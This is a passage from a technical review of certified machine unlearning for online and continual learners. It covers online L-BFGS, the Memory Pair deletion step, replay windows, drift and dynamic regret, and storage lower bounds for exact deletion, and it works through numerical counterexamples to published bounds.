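Suppose a loss has curvature 1 in the first direction and 4 in the second. A move of v = (1, 1) then changes the gradient by r = (1, 4). If this is the only stored pair and the next gradient is (1, 0), then a is 0.2, which leaves q = (0.8, −0.8). Scaling by 5/17 gives (0.235, −0.235), b is −0.141, and the result is (0.576, 0.106). The exact Newton direction is (1, 0), so one pair gives only a rough answer. For the gradient (1, 4), which equals the stored r, the result is (1, 1), the exact Newton direction.

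Mokhtari and Ribeiro (2014), in *Global Convergence of Online Limited Memory BFGS*, count (4p + 1)d multiplications per step for this procedure, where d is the number of parameters and p is the number of stored pairs. With 1,000 parameters and ten pairs, that is 41,000 multiplications, compared with about a million for multiplying by a full matrix. The pairs take 80 kilobytes, compared with 2 megabytes for the symmetric matrix and 4 kilobytes for a plain OGD model.

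In a stream, the learner must compute both gradients of a pair on the same item. Otherwise r would mix curvature with the difference between two items. This requires a second gradient computation in every round. Each item's loss must also be strongly convex, which guarantees that vᵀr is positive. If vᵀr were negative, K could make the learner step in a direction that increases the loss. As with OGD, strong convexity usually requires a penalty on the parameters.

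Mokhtari and Ribeiro prove that when samples are drawn independently and step sizes shrink suitably, the expected excess loss falls at least as fast as order 1/t. Plain stochastic gradient descent has the same rate, and they note that even exact Hessians would not improve it, because the randomness of single gradients dominates near the optimum. Online L-BFGS can still reduce the constant factor substantially. In their test of predicting clicks on search advertisements from 174,026 binary features, it needed less than 1% of the data that gradient descent needed for similar accuracy. Storing ten pairs for a model of that size takes about 14 megabytes, compared with 61 gigabytes for the symmetric matrix.

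### The Memory Pair

In August 2025, Kennon Stewart proposed the Memory Pair, which gives online L-BFGS a deletion step that mirrors its learning step. When an item arrives in round t, the learner makes the update

w becomes w − ηₜK∇fₜ(w)

To delete item u, it steps the other way and adds Gaussian noise:

w becomes w + K∇fᵤ(w) + noise

The learner fixes in advance the number k of deletions it will honour and the overall target (ε, δ), then gives each deletion an equal share, ε/k and δ/k. The noise scale is

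σ = (L/μ) · k√(2 ln(1.25k/δ))/ε

A running account stops further deletions when the privacy budget is used up or the regret becomes too high.

For steps 1/(μt), the regret theorem gives a bound that holds with high probability:

(L²/(μc))(1 + ln T) + kLσ√(2 ln(1/δ′))

Here c is a lower bound on the eigenvalues of K, and δ′ is the allowed chance that the noise is unusually large. The first term accounts for regret from learning and the second for regret from deletions. Under the theorem, the Memory Pair would have logarithmic regret and a memory that doesn't grow with the stream, which would make it attractive for a small machine.

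### A deletion step that is too long

The learning step contains the step size ηₜ, which shrinks over time, but the deletion step in the certificate theorem omits ηₜ. The guessing game with half the squared error, ½(w − y)², shows the effect. The curvature is then 1, so K = 1, and steps of 1/t again produce the running mean.

After the usual five numbers, the model is 0.6. Deleting the 0.8 adds 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and moves the model to 0.4. The reference run is at 0.48, so the residual falls from 0.12 to 0.08. If the same request arrives after a million rounds, with the model settled at 0.6, the deleted number's remaining influence is about 0.0000006, but the deletion step still moves the model by 0.2. The model would have been more than 300,000 times closer to the reference run without that step.

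The cause is a mismatch of scale. The Newton deletion step divides by the total curvature of all retained items, which grows with the stream. The curvature pairs describe the loss on one item, so K stays the same size. Dividing the deletion step by τ corrects the mismatch. In the running-mean example, the residual is then the distance between the current model and the model just before the item arrived, divided by τ.

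### What the noise hides

The factor L/μ in the noise scale bounds the length of the deletion step, but a certificate needs a bound on the residual after that step. The Memory Pair's proof never compares the corrected model with the reference run. It treats each deletion as the release of a vector no longer than L/μ and adds up the privacy losses. In the one-dimensional game, the noise happens to be large enough, but mainly because the deletion step is too large and creates an error about the size of the step.

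With more than one parameter, the curvature pairs cause a further problem. Hu and colleagues prove their noise-only guarantee for learners whose next model depends only on the current model and the new item. L-BFGS does not meet this condition because its next model also depends on the stored pairs. In the example above, when the gradient is (1, 0), a learner holding the pair (1, 1), (1, 4) moves along −(0.576, 0.106), while one with an empty memory moves along −(1, 0). If the pair came from a deleted item, the next published model would reflect that item even if noise had completely hidden the difference between the current parameters. The certificate for the whole sequence of models therefore doesn't follow from noise on the parameters alone.

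### How one deletion can cost linear regret

The regret bound includes the extra loss from each deletion for only a single round. But the learner keeps using the noisy model, and with step sizes of 1/t it corrects the error slowly.

Suppose the learner adds noise ξ with standard deviation σ in round τ. In the running mean, the update in each later round s multiplies the error by 1 − 1/s. The product of these factors from τ + 1 to t is τ/t, so an error of ξ is still ξ/2 after the stream has doubled in length. The expected extra loss in the following round is ½σ²(τ/t)². Summed over the rest of the stream, this is about

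½σ²τ(1 − τ/T)

For a deletion at τ = T/2, it equals σ²T/8. With a fixed σ, this grows linearly in T, so a single deletion is enough to invalidate the claimed logarithmic regret.

If all guesses and targets lie between 0 and 1, then L = μ = 1, and one deletion at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 needs σ ≈ 9.7. Over a million rounds, this noise adds about 11.7 million to the expected loss, but the theorem's bound includes only about 29 for it, taking δ′ = 0.01. Projecting the noisy model back into the interval reduces the extra loss but doesn't change how it grows with the number of rounds. If the model was at 0.5 before the noise was added, the projection usually puts it at 0 or 1, and the extra loss is about 30,000.

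The bound's noise term also omits the factor √d in the length of the noise vector, where d is the number of parameters. With 1,000 parameters, the term understates how far the noise moves the model by a factor of about 30, even in the one round that the bound counts.

Making σ proportional to the residual fixes this. In the running mean, a deleted item's remaining influence is at most 1/τ, so noise of 9.7/τ is enough even without a deletion step. The extra regret from a deletion halfway through a million rounds then falls below 0.0001. Hu and colleagues' passive method scales the noise with remaining influence in this way for OGD. For online L-BFGS in many dimensions, a proof that the residual also shrinks is still missing, and it would have to cover the curvature pairs as well as the parameters.

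Larger steps after a deletion would also remove the noise faster. Resetting the step size to its initial value sets the running mean to the next number. This erases all the noise, but also everything else the model had learned, so it is the same as the restart procedure.

### The learning term and the deletion budget

The first term of the regret bound is also flawed. Its proof assumes that whenever the learner's loss exceeds the comparator's, a step brings the model closer to the comparator, apart from a small term that shrinks with the step size. This holds for plain gradient steps but can fail when the gradient is multiplied by K. For example, if the model is at (−1, 2) relative to the comparator and the loss is nearly linear with gradient (1, 1), the learner's loss is higher by about 1. If K is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.25, a step of size η then increases the squared distance by about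 η.

Measuring distance on a scale set by K would solve the problem if K were fixed, but K changes as curvature pairs enter and leave the memory. The bound therefore has no valid proof against an adversary, even without deletions. It is better supported for independent draws, because Mokhtari and Ribeiro's 1/t rate adds up to log T over the stream.

Even if the proof held, the constant could make the bound too large to be useful. Mokhtari and Ribeiro's analysis guarantees only that the eigenvalues of K are at least 1/((d + p)β). With 1,000 parameters, ten pairs, L = 2, μ = 0.5 and β = 2, the learning term after a million rounds is about 240,000, while the corresponding bound for OGD is 59.

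The deletion budget comes from a separate theorem, which sets the step size to D/√S, where S is the sum of squared gradient lengths so far. For a target average regret a, it allows

k ≤ (aT − LD√(cCS)) / (Lσ√(2 ln(1/δ′)))

where C is an upper bound on the eigenvalues of K. The numerator is the total regret allowed minus the part needed for learning, and the denominator is the charge per deletion. The idea of a capacity that grows as more data arrive suits a stream better than a limit fixed at the end of training.

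But σ itself depends on k. With a million rounds, a = 0.01, all the other constants equal to 1, and S at its maximum of T, the formula allows 306 deletions if σ is set to the noise for one deletion, σ ≈ 9.7. Planning for 306 deletions requires far more noise for each, so the formula allows only 16 when σ follows the Memory Pair's own rule.

The regret bound also adds too little for each deletion here, though the consequences are milder. With steps of about 1/√t, the noise fades over roughly √τ rounds and adds about σ²√τ/4 to the loss in the one-dimensional game. This is sublinear, but without projection it comes to about 17,000 for σ ≈ 9.7 and τ = 500,000. Noise therefore lasts longest with the steps that give logarithmic regret.

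The only experiment on the Memory Pair used MNIST digits as a stream of insertions. The learner's regret per round fell close to zero, as it did for AdaGrad, a gradient method that adapts its step sizes. The experiment included no deletions, so it did not test the certificate, the deletion charge or the budget.

### Regret can recover while the state stays displaced

Two later studies did test deletion, on small simulated streams. Stewart (2026), in *Shape of Memory*, compared OGD with Online Newton Step, which keeps the full matrix

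A = λI + Σ ggᵀ

and moves the model along −A⁻¹g. The matrix resembles the one in ridge regression, but it contains gradients at the models the learner happened to visit. Subtracting a deleted item's ggᵀ is therefore not exact, as with the running gradient sum of follow-the-regularized-leader.

The test had two parameters and 400 rounds. After round 200, the learner deleted the ten most recent items. Stewart ran the test with 20 random seeds and also tried shrinking the eigenvalues of A at deletion to see whether weakening the memory would help.

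On drifting data, OGD took 78 rounds on average to return to its earlier level of regret. Online Newton Step took 0.05 rounds on average, which means that 19 of the 20 seeds recovered immediately and the other took one round. However, the deletion had displaced Online Newton Step's parameters by about 0.065, and they did not return to the reference path. The direction of its matrix also remained unstable relative to the reference run, so regret alone was not enough to judge whether the deletion was complete.

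That negative result is useful because it shows that loss and regret cannot verify a deletion. The comparison between ways of shrinking A gives much weaker evidence, so Stewart's conclusion that mild shrinking disturbs the learner least has little support. The average overshoot after deletion ranged from 1.03 to 1.43 across treatments, but the standard deviations ranged from 4.8 to 6.5. One extreme seed out of 20 would produce standard deviations like these, more than four times the mean. The final regrets of the best and worst treatments were also close, at 5.40 and 5.75.

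### Correcting the parameters, the pairs or both

The second study applied eight interventions to online L-BFGS and compared each with the reference run. The default setting had 25 parameters, ten curvature pairs and 5,000 rounds. The learner deleted five items after round 500, and Stewart followed its state for the remaining 4,500 rounds. The 108 configurations varied the memory size, the condition number, the drift and the choice of deleted items. One kind of stream used quadratic losses similar to half the squared error, and the other used logistic regression with a small penalty.

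The distance between two states combined the Euclidean distance between their parameters with a comparison of how the matrices K from their pairs acted on 32 test vectors. The table adds up this distance over all later rounds. Exact replay of the whole stream has a distance of zero by definition.

| Intervention | Median total distance | Mean total distance | Better than doing nothing | Exact recovery |
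|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 444,022 | 16.9 million | – | 0% |
| Newton correction of parameters only | 436,636 | 56.2 million | 57% | 0% |
| Drop pairs from deleted items | 448,283 | 15.9 million | 33% | 0% |
| Empty the curvature memory | 445,063 | 15.3 million | 37% | 0% |
| Reset everything and continue | 438,526 | 48.0 million | 36% | 0% |
| Replay the last p items | 1.07 | 15.6 million | 46% | 33% |
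| Replay the last 5p items | 0 | 14.9 million | 77% | 56% |

On average, correcting only the parameters was more than three times as bad as doing nothing. But the correction helped slightly in the median configuration, and it helped in 57% of configurations. A minority of very large failures produced the high mean, so the correction is still risky.

The mismatch between corrected parameters and uncorrected pairs, to which Stewart attributes the failures, is real but can't be the whole explanation. When the deleted items were chosen at random, the correction raised the distance from 188 to 322 at the moment of deletion, before any later step had used the pairs. For items with large gradients, it raised the distance from 203 to 388. In both cases, the memory no longer contained a pair from a deleted item. The Newton correction had moved the parameters to the wrong place, as it can for any running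 learner whose later updates have already reduced an item's influence. It helped at first only for recent deletions, reducing the distance from 331 to 123.

The logistic streams raise a larger doubt. Their median total distance was about a million with no intervention, against 1.1 for the quadratic streams, so they almost certainly dominate the pooled means. With a penalty of 0.05, the best logistic model's parameter vector has a length of at most about 5.3, because a longer one would have a higher loss than the all-zero model. Two learners hundreds of units apart can't both be near such a model, so at least one of them had gone badly wrong before or during the test. Stewart suggests that a lack of convexity is the cause, but logistic regression with this penalty is strongly convex. Unsuitable steps or unstable curvature estimates seem more likely.

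Dropping the pairs that came from deleted items did little because those pairs leave the memory anyway, after at most p further updates. By then the item has already changed the parameters, which have produced new gradients and pairs. In a separate test of 700 rounds, Stewart found that the distance persisted well beyond 2p rounds after the deletion. Larger memories usually slowed the recovery.

### A certificate for the whole state

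Stewart's state-level certificate, whose noise rule appeared earlier, needs a bound r on the distance between the learner's full state and the reference run's. The proposed bound for round t is

r = q^(t−τ) Δ + Σₛ q^(t−1−s) ηₛeₛ, where s runs from τ to t − 1

Δ is the distance just after the deletion, and ηₛeₛ bounds any further disturbance in round s. The factor q < 1 comes from the assumption that one update on the same item multiplies the distance between any two states, parameters and pairs together, by at most q. If q = 0.99 and nothing disturbs the runs further, a distance of 0.12 falls below 0.001 after 477 rounds, so waiting would reduce the noise needed.

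Stewart's own measurements conflict with the assumption. With 20 pairs on the logistic stream, the fitted factor was above 1 just after the deletion, so the distance grew. Some quadratic streams showed the same growth at intermediate memory sizes. A fixed q is also incompatible with steps of 1/t, which shrink errors more and more slowly.

The learner also has to set Δ from an upper bound, and a higher bound requires more noise. The median distance between the parameters with no intervention was 186. Hiding that distance at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 would require adding noise with σ of about 1,800 to every parameter.

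The chosen distance also misses some differences in what is stored, because doubling both v and r in a pair leaves K unchanged. Two memories can therefore be at distance zero and still contain different numbers. Adding noise to the pairs would address this, but pairs become very short as the steps shrink, and noise could easily make vᵀr negative. A workable certificate might instead cover only K's effect on future updates, with the raw pairs kept hidden from the observer. That would be a weaker guarantee than one covering everything stored.

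### Replaying a recent window

Replay needs no residual bound. The learner keeps the last s items and its full state from just before them, and it deletes one of those items by replaying the window without it. The resulting parameters and curvature pairs are exactly those it would have had without the item, so Δ = 0 and the learner needs no noise.

If the deleted item arrived before the window, the saved state already contains its influence, and replay can't remove it. In the benchmark, replaying p items recovered the state exactly in a third of the configurations, which matches the share of deletions that were recent. Replaying 5p items did no better with 5 or 10 pairs, but with 20 pairs, which gives a window of 100 items, recovery was exact every time, even for deletions described as random. Five items drawn at random from 500 rounds would all fall in the last 100 only about once in 3,400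 draws, so the benchmark probably chose them from a more recent part of the stream. Its success rate is therefore not a reliable estimate for requests to delete old data.

A learner can keep the saved state current by running a second copy of L-BFGS that trails s rounds behind and processes each item as it leaves the window. With 1,000 parameters, ten pairs and a window of 100 items, the two states and the items take about 570 kilobytes. The trailing copy doubles the work per round, and each deletion takes at most 100 extra updates. The learner must erase the deleted item from the window so that the trailing copy never processes it.

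At one item a minute, a window of 100 items handles only deletion requests made within 100 minutes of an item's arrival. A longer window extends that period but uses 4 kilobytes for each added item. Items older than the window still need either a full replay or a proven bound on their remaining influence on the model.

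## Streams that drift and models that are not convex

Most of the bounds above assume strongly convex losses, a comparator that changes only after a deletion, or both. But neural network losses are not convex, and in many streams the best model keeps changing.

### Regret against a moving target

Suppose the number in the guessing game is 0 for the first half of a million rounds and 1 for the second half. The best fixed guess, 0.5, has a total loss of 250,000. The running mean also has a total loss of about 250,000, so its regret is close to zero even though its guesses are bad throughout the second half.

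Dynamic regret reveals the failure by comparing the learner with the best model for each round, w*ₜ:

Dynamic regret = Σₜ [fₜ(wₜ) − fₜ(w*ₜ)]

No learner can keep this small if the best model jumps around in every round, so the bounds also depend on the total variation of the best model:

V = Σₜ ‖w*ₜ − w*ₜ₋₁‖

In this example V is 1, because the best guess moves once, from 0 to 1. The running mean has a dynamic regret of about 250,000. A learner with a fixed step of 0.25 moves halfway to each new number, so its losses after the switch are 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, which total less than 1.4.

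Fixed steps also make deletion easier here. An item's influence halves every round and falls below a billionth after 30 rounds. Deletion noise fades just as fast and adds at most about 1.33σ² to the expected loss, however long the stream. With the running mean, the loss added by the same noise can grow with the number of rounds. Fixed steps do worse when nothing drifts. On fair coin flips, the fixed-step learner never settles at 0.5, which adds about 83,000 to its total loss over a million rounds.

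### When the deletions cause the drift

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning for Streaming Forgetting*, study a model that has finished training and then receives a stream of deletion requests. No new data arrive, so the best model moves only because the dataset shrinks, and T counts requests. Their method, SAFE, handles each request as follows:

1. It updates the average gradient of the retained items at the original model w₀ by subtracting the deleted items' gradients from a stored total.
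2. It estimates what a retrained model would predict for the deleted items, by reweighting the original model's class probabilities. The weights reflect changes in the class sizes and in Gaussian distributions fitted to random projections of the features.
3. It takes one step of fixed length from w₀, in a direction meant to preserve accuracy on the retained items and bring the predictions on deleted items closer to those estimates.
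4. It adds Gaussian noise.

SAFE starts from w₀ again for the next request. It doesn't need the retained items, but it stores w₀, one gradient and the class statistics. It also keeps every item that people asked it to erase, because steps 2 and 3 use all the items deleted so far.

Shen and colleagues assume bounded gradients and models of length at most W, but not convexity. They state that with a step size of order 1/√T, dynamic regret is of order √T + V and every published model meets an (ε, δ) guarantee.

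The regret bound is false even for convex losses. A counterexample is a dataset of 20,000 zeros and 20,000 ones, for which the original guess is 0.5. The first of 10,000 requests removes all the ones, and each later request removes a single zero. The best guess moves to 0 and stays there, so V is 0.5. With W = 1 and a step length of 1/√T = 0.01, SAFE never gets further than 0.01 from 0.5 before noise. It loses at least 0.24 per request, or 2,400 in total, while √T + V is about 100. The loss grows in proportion to T because SAFE never builds on its previous step. The proof bounds the excess loss using the change in step direction between successive requests. Here the direction stays the same after the first request, so the excess loss would be zero according to the proof.

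The noise alone would also make the regret linear, because Shen and colleagues set its variance to W√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, which doesn't shrink with T. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the noise in this example adds about 9.7 to the expected loss at every request.

Even this much noise doesn't establish the certificate. SAFE uses a standard deviation of 3.1, but the classical rule would require 19.4, because two models of length at most 1 can be a distance of 2 apart. Repeated releases weaken the protection further, since an observer who averages all 10,000 published models removes most of the noise and recovers w₀, which was trained on every deleted item, to within about 0.04. SAFE therefore has no valid regret bound or certificate.

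The experiments support it as a fast heuristic. In the main test, each of 20 requests removed 400 random images. The table gives average accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | Retrained, test images | SAFE, test images | Retrained, retained images | SAFE, retained images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0 | 98.6 | 99.7 | 99.3 |
| Fashion | 90.4 | 89.2 | 96.4 | 92.0 |
| CIFAR10 | 91.2 | 88.3 | 97.6 | 94.5 |
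| TinyImagenet | 42.5 | 42.2 | 75.6 | 49.6 |

On CIFAR10, SAFE took 2.55 seconds per request, compared with 12.90 for the next-fastest method. Shen and colleagues report no ε or δ for these tests, and noise on the scale of their theorem would have destroyed the accuracy. The deletions were also random, so they barely changed the data distribution. In a harder test, the researchers gradually removed one class. On MNIST, SAFE then recognized an average of 31% of test images from that class, compared with 94% for retraining. On CIFAR10, SAFE recognized 60% and retraining 73%.

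*Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) proves a guarantee for the same kind of request stream, but only for smooth, strongly convex losses. After each request, the learner takes a fixed number of noisy gradient steps on the retained items. The guarantee compares the learner with a reference run that never contained the items in the current request but processed all earlier deletions in the same way. With this reference, the noise and the loss of accuracy both stay bounded however many requests arrive.

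The tradeoff is a narrower certificate. Each request gets its own guarantee, and these don't combine into one for all the deleted items together. Benarroch and colleagues also assume that requests are independent, which fails if a whole organization's users leave together. They further assume that nobody can access an old model once the next one is out, which an online learner that publishes in every round can rarely ensure.

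### How a small residual can grow

When the loss is not convex, an update can push two models further apart. The loss (w² − 1)² has minima at −1 and 1 and curves downwards around 0. Suppose a deleted item had moved the model from −0.01 to 0.01. Small gradient steps then take the learner to 1 and the reference run to −1, so the residual grows from 0.02 to 2, and masking it takes a hundred times as much noise. A correction computed from the curvature near the learner's final model would not reveal the other minimum.

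*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) bounds the residual without requiring convexity. It limits the norm of the model's parameters or gradients and adds noise during fine-tuning on the retained data. If the parameter norm cannot exceed 1, for example, any two models are at most 2 apart, whatever the shape of the loss. However, the learner has to keep the retained data and tolerate noise set for the worst case.

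Adding noise without such a bound does not produce a certificate. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) lists Hessian-based deletion from a CIFAR-100 classifier as uncertified, even though the procedure ends by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every parameter.

### Deleting tasks in continual learning

In continual learning, a model learns a sequence of tasks, each with its own dataset, and should remain good at the earlier ones. Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, study requests to delete whole tasks. At each task, their learner minimizes

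average loss on the new task + (λ/2)‖w − wₜ₋₁‖²

The penalty keeps the new model close to the previous one. In the guessing game with λ = 2, each update moves the guess halfway to the new number, as the fixed-step learner does.

The published model's excess loss on the retained tasks can be split into two parts. The first comes from learning in sequence, and is the gap between a model retrained on the retained tasks in order and the best single model for all those tasks. The second comes from deletion, and is the gap between the published model and the retrained one. Reducing one part can increase the other, because a learner that preserves what it learned from old tasks also preserves what it learned from the deleted ones.

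The theory assumes that models stay within a distance R of the starting point, where gradients are at most L and curvature lies between μ and β. The losses need not be convex, since μ may be negative, but the penalty strength λ must exceed −μ to make each task's training problem convex.

The bound on the first part is of little use for long sequences. When μ is positive, it approaches a limit of at least 2LR as the number of tasks grows. Any two models in the region are at most 2R apart, so their losses differ by at most 2LR anyway. When μ is negative, the bound grows exponentially.

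The results on deletion are more informative. The simplest method, natural forgetting, leaves the model alone and adds noise to the published copy. A task moves the model by at most L/λ when the learner trains on it, and each later retained task multiplies that influence by at most

γ = λ/(μ + λ)

After j later tasks, the residual is therefore at most (L/λ)γʲ, and the bounds for several deleted tasks add up. With L = 2 and μ = 0.5, a penalty of λ = 5 gives a bound of 0.4 immediately and 0.15 after ten tasks, while λ = 0.5 gives 4 immediately and 0.004 after ten. The better penalty depends on how old the deleted tasks usually are.

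If μ is negative, γ exceeds 1 and the bound grows as the data age. With μ = −0.5 and λ = 1.5, it is about 3,300 times larger after 20 tasks. The certificate remains formally valid for non-convex losses, but the argument that old data lose influence no longer supports it.

### Correcting the sequence with stored curvature

For more accurate deletion, Hu, Duan and Zhang store the change each task made to the model and an approximate Hessian Hᵢ of the task's loss. To delete a task, the learner multiplies its change by λ(Hᵢ + λI)⁻¹ for every later retained task i, then subtracts the result from the model.

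In the earlier five-number example, with the learner that moves halfway each time, the third number lowered the guess by 0.0375. The two later updates each halved that effect, leaving 0.0094. Adding this back moves the final guess from 0.659 to 0.669, which is the exact answer. The Newton formula had tripled the error.

Separate curvature records also help when several deletions interact. If the owners of the third and fourth numbers both withdraw, the learner leaves the fourth update out of the calculation for the third. The result, 0.5875, is again exact. Adding two precomputed vectors, as in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, would give 0.578.

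For losses that are not quadratic, an error remains. If the Hessian changes smoothly and the stored version is exact, this error depends on the square of the distance between the runs, so it is small when they are close. But its bound contains the same factor γ, so negative curvature causes the same problem.

Deleting a task learned before the previous deletion adds further error, because the stored changes and Hessians come from a run that still included the previously deleted task. A hybrid method therefore corrects only for tasks learned since the previous deletion and relies on natural forgetting for older ones. It can discard its records after each deletion, so its memory use depends on the longest gap between requests instead of the length of the stream.

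The main experiment split CIFAR-100 into 30 tasks. The learner trained a three-layer classifier with 419,684 parameters on top of a pretrained network. The times include learning the tasks, and the last column gives the measured distance from the retrained model.

| Method | Time | Peak GPU memory | Final residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 951 s | 932 MB | 0 |
| Gauss–Newton Hessian | 269 s | 5,679 MB | 0.0087 |
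| Gauss–Newton hybrid | 265 s | 2,232 MB | 0.0463 |
| Diagonal Hessian | 284 s | 1,130 MB | 0.0094 |
| Diagonal hybrid | 278 s | 1,114 MB | 0.0451 |
| Natural forgetting | 261 s | 974 MB | 0.0835 |

The diagonal Hessian looks like the best compromise. It stores only one curvature value per parameter and task, yet its residual was nearly as small as that of the Gauss–Newton approximation, which took five times as much memory. Natural forgetting makes no corrections, so its time of about 261 seconds was spent on learning alone. The diagonal corrections added 23 seconds to that, and retraining added 690. With the diagonal Hessian, the hybrid saved little memory and made the residual almost five times larger.

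In a test of the certificate, the diagonal method had a proven bound of 0.0227 and a measured residual of 0.0037. Accuracy stayed close to that of retraining whether the noise was scaled to the bound or to the measured residual. With this many parameters, however, that result depends strongly on the privacy level. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the classical rule would turn a bound of 0.0227 into noise that moves the model by about 143. The constants in the bound are also estimates, and the certificate may not hold if they are wrong.

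By default, the method uses the secret-state design described earlier, so the certificate covers only the published models, considered individually. Hu, Duan and Zhang also give versions that protect the internal model.

### Following an item for a limited number of steps

*LMCleaner*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, deletes harmful or private text while a language model is still training. It tracks the text's influence through a short window of training steps, removes the influence it has tracked, and adds noise to mask the rest. The recursion resembles the one behind stored vectors, but the window means the method doesn't have to track influence through the whole run. The method comes with a certificate and ran more than 100 times faster than competing methods while preserving the model's general abilities.

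Whether a short window is enough depends on the step sizes. For the learner that moves halfway to each number, ten updates reduce an item's influence by a factor of about 1,000. For the running mean, an item from round 1,000 still has 91% of its initial influence after another 100 rounds. In a non-convex model, the influence may grow after the window ends. Setting the noise therefore requires a proven limit on the influence outside the window, and experiments showing that most influence is recent cannot provide one.

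The optimizer can also preserve traces of an item. AdamW, which is widely used for language models, keeps running averages of the gradients and of their squares. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) and *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (2026) therefore track a disturbance through the parameters and both averages, which takes 3d numbers for a model with d parameters. With the common decay rate of 0.999, an item's squared gradient still has 37% of its initial weight in the second average after 1,000 steps, and correcting only the parameters would not remove it.

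A window also takes memory. If a learner computes the influence only after a request, it needs the training items and the model from each step in the window, or some way to reconstruct them. Saving 100 copies of a billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes 200 gigabytes.

### Learning from partial feedback

In a multi-armed bandit problem, the learner picks one of several options and sees only that option's reward. *Unlearning Offline Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* studies the offline version, where the learner chooses an option from a fixed record of past rewards. Its learner ranks options by their average reward minus a penalty for few observations, so the ranking needs only an average and a count for each option.

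The learner can then remove deleted rewards exactly, as it would from a running mean. The paper compares this method, called rollback, with adding noise to the scores. Noise can do better when the deleted rewards belong to the best option and the privacy requirement is loose, because the learner still benefits from the deleted data. But with ten options, 10,000 observations, 1,000 of them for the affected option, and ten deletions, noise is preferable by the paper's threshold only above ε ≈ 19 at δ = 0.00001. A guarantee that weak provides very little protection, so rollback is the practical choice.

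The analysis assumes that people's decisions to delete their data do not depend on their rewards. If only people with low rewards withdrew, the remaining average would be too high even after exact removal.

No online counterpart with a regret bound appears to exist. One is hard to build because an online learner's choices determine which rewards it sees. Suppose a bad reward leads it to abandon option A, and the person who supplied that reward later requests deletion. Without that reward, the learner might have kept trying A, but it has no record of the rewards A would have given. Even with unlimited memory, it can't replay the reference run from its own data. Restarting and differential privacy still work because neither needs the missing rewards.

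## How much information deletion forces a learner to store

The exact deletion methods in earlier sections all store something besides the model, such as the stream or a d × d matrix. For some learning tasks, no algorithm can avoid this, even with unlimited computing time. Researchers prove this by encoding a string of bits in the training data and recovering the string from what the learner stored.

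### Reading a hidden string from stored data

*Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that trains once on n items, stores some data, and then answers one deletion request of any size. The request includes the deleted items themselves. In one of the paper's tasks, each item is a position on a line with a label of 0 or 1. The learner must decide whether some threshold fits the data, with every 0 at or below it and every 1 above it. Without deletions, the learner can decide this from just two numbers, the highest position of a 0 and the lowest position of a 1.

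Suppose a sender has m secret bits. For each bit i, the sender adds two items. The first is a 0 at position 2i + 1. The second is a 1, at position 2i + 1 if the bit is 0 and at 2i + 2 if the bit is 1. The sender trains the learner on these 2m items and passes only the learner's stored data to a receiver.

The receiver recovers the bits in order. For bit i, it asks the learner to delete every 0 except the one at 2i + 1, and every 1 that belongs to an earlier bit. It can name these items because it knows the positions of the 0s and has already recovered the earlier bits. The lowest remaining 1 then belongs to bit i. A threshold fits if this 1 is above the remaining 0, and none fits if the two share a position. The receiver then returns to the original copy of the stored data and repeats these steps for the next bit.

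For the string 101, the receiver gets these answers:

| Bit | Remaining 0 | Lowest remaining 1 | Does a threshold fit? | Recovered bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | yes | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | no | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | yes | 1 |

This works for every string, so different strings must produce different stored data. There are 2^m strings, so the learner must store at least m = n/2 bits. With a million items, that is 500,000 bits for a task that needed only two numbers before. If the line has N positions, the general bound is of order min(n, N).

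### How the task changes the bound

The receiver above deletes most of the data, but Ghazi and colleagues also give a task where deleting two items is enough. The learner must return a threshold with the fewest errors, and the labels are noisy, so no threshold fits perfectly. Each secret bit is encoded as four neighbouring points, labelled 1, 0, 1, 0 for a 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 for a 1. Deleting the outer two points leaves either 0, 1 or 1, 0. The threshold between the remaining points has fewer errors than any other if they are labelled 0, 1, and is not among the best if they are labelled 1, 0, so the learner's answer reveals the bit. Since each bit takes four points, the learner must store at least n/4 bits.

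If some threshold fits all the data, a learner that finds it by binary search can store far less. It starts in the middle of the line and keeps halving the range until it reaches a threshold that fits. It stores this threshold and the number of errors for each threshold it tried. After a deletion, it subtracts the errors on the deleted items and returns the first threshold on its path with no errors left, which is also where retraining would stop. For N positions and n items, the storage is of order log N · log n, or about 400 bits when both are a million.

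Allowing one extra model can greatly reduce the storage that exact deletion requires. Suppose every allowed model labels exactly one of N positions 1 and all others 0. Exact deletion then requires on the order of N bits when the dataset size n is large enough. If all the items have label 0, the learner must choose a position that holds no items, so after a deletion it must know which positions still hold any. If the learner may also return the model that labels everything 0, it needs only on the order of log N + log n bits.

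### Eluder dimension

*The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms* (Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues, 2025) extends the hidden-string argument to any class of yes-or-no models. The learner must say whether some model in the class fits all the items that remain after deletion.

The bound uses the eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest list of labelled points where, at each step, at least two models fit all the earlier labels but disagree about the next point. For thresholds, one such list is positions 1, 2, 3 and so on, all labelled 0. After five of these labels, the threshold could be at 5 or anywhere above it, so the label of position 6 is still undetermined. The list can continue through all N positions, which makes the eluder dimension N. The order matters because if position N came first and was labelled 0, it would determine every other label.

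If the hypothesis class has eluder dimension E, the learner must store on the order of min(n, E) bits. The hidden string now encodes which points on the list appear in the data.

An approximate certificate reduces the storage requirement by only a constant factor for any fixed δ below 1/2. If no model fits the remaining items, the reference run answers "yes" with probability 0. The (ε, δ) inequality multiplies that probability by e^ε and adds δ, so the learner can answer "yes" with probability at most δ.

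A class that is easy to learn online can still require a lot of storage for deletion. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best online learner when some model in the class fits every label. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues construct a class where this dimension is constant, yet deletion requires storing on the order of n bits, even if only a constant number of people withdraw.

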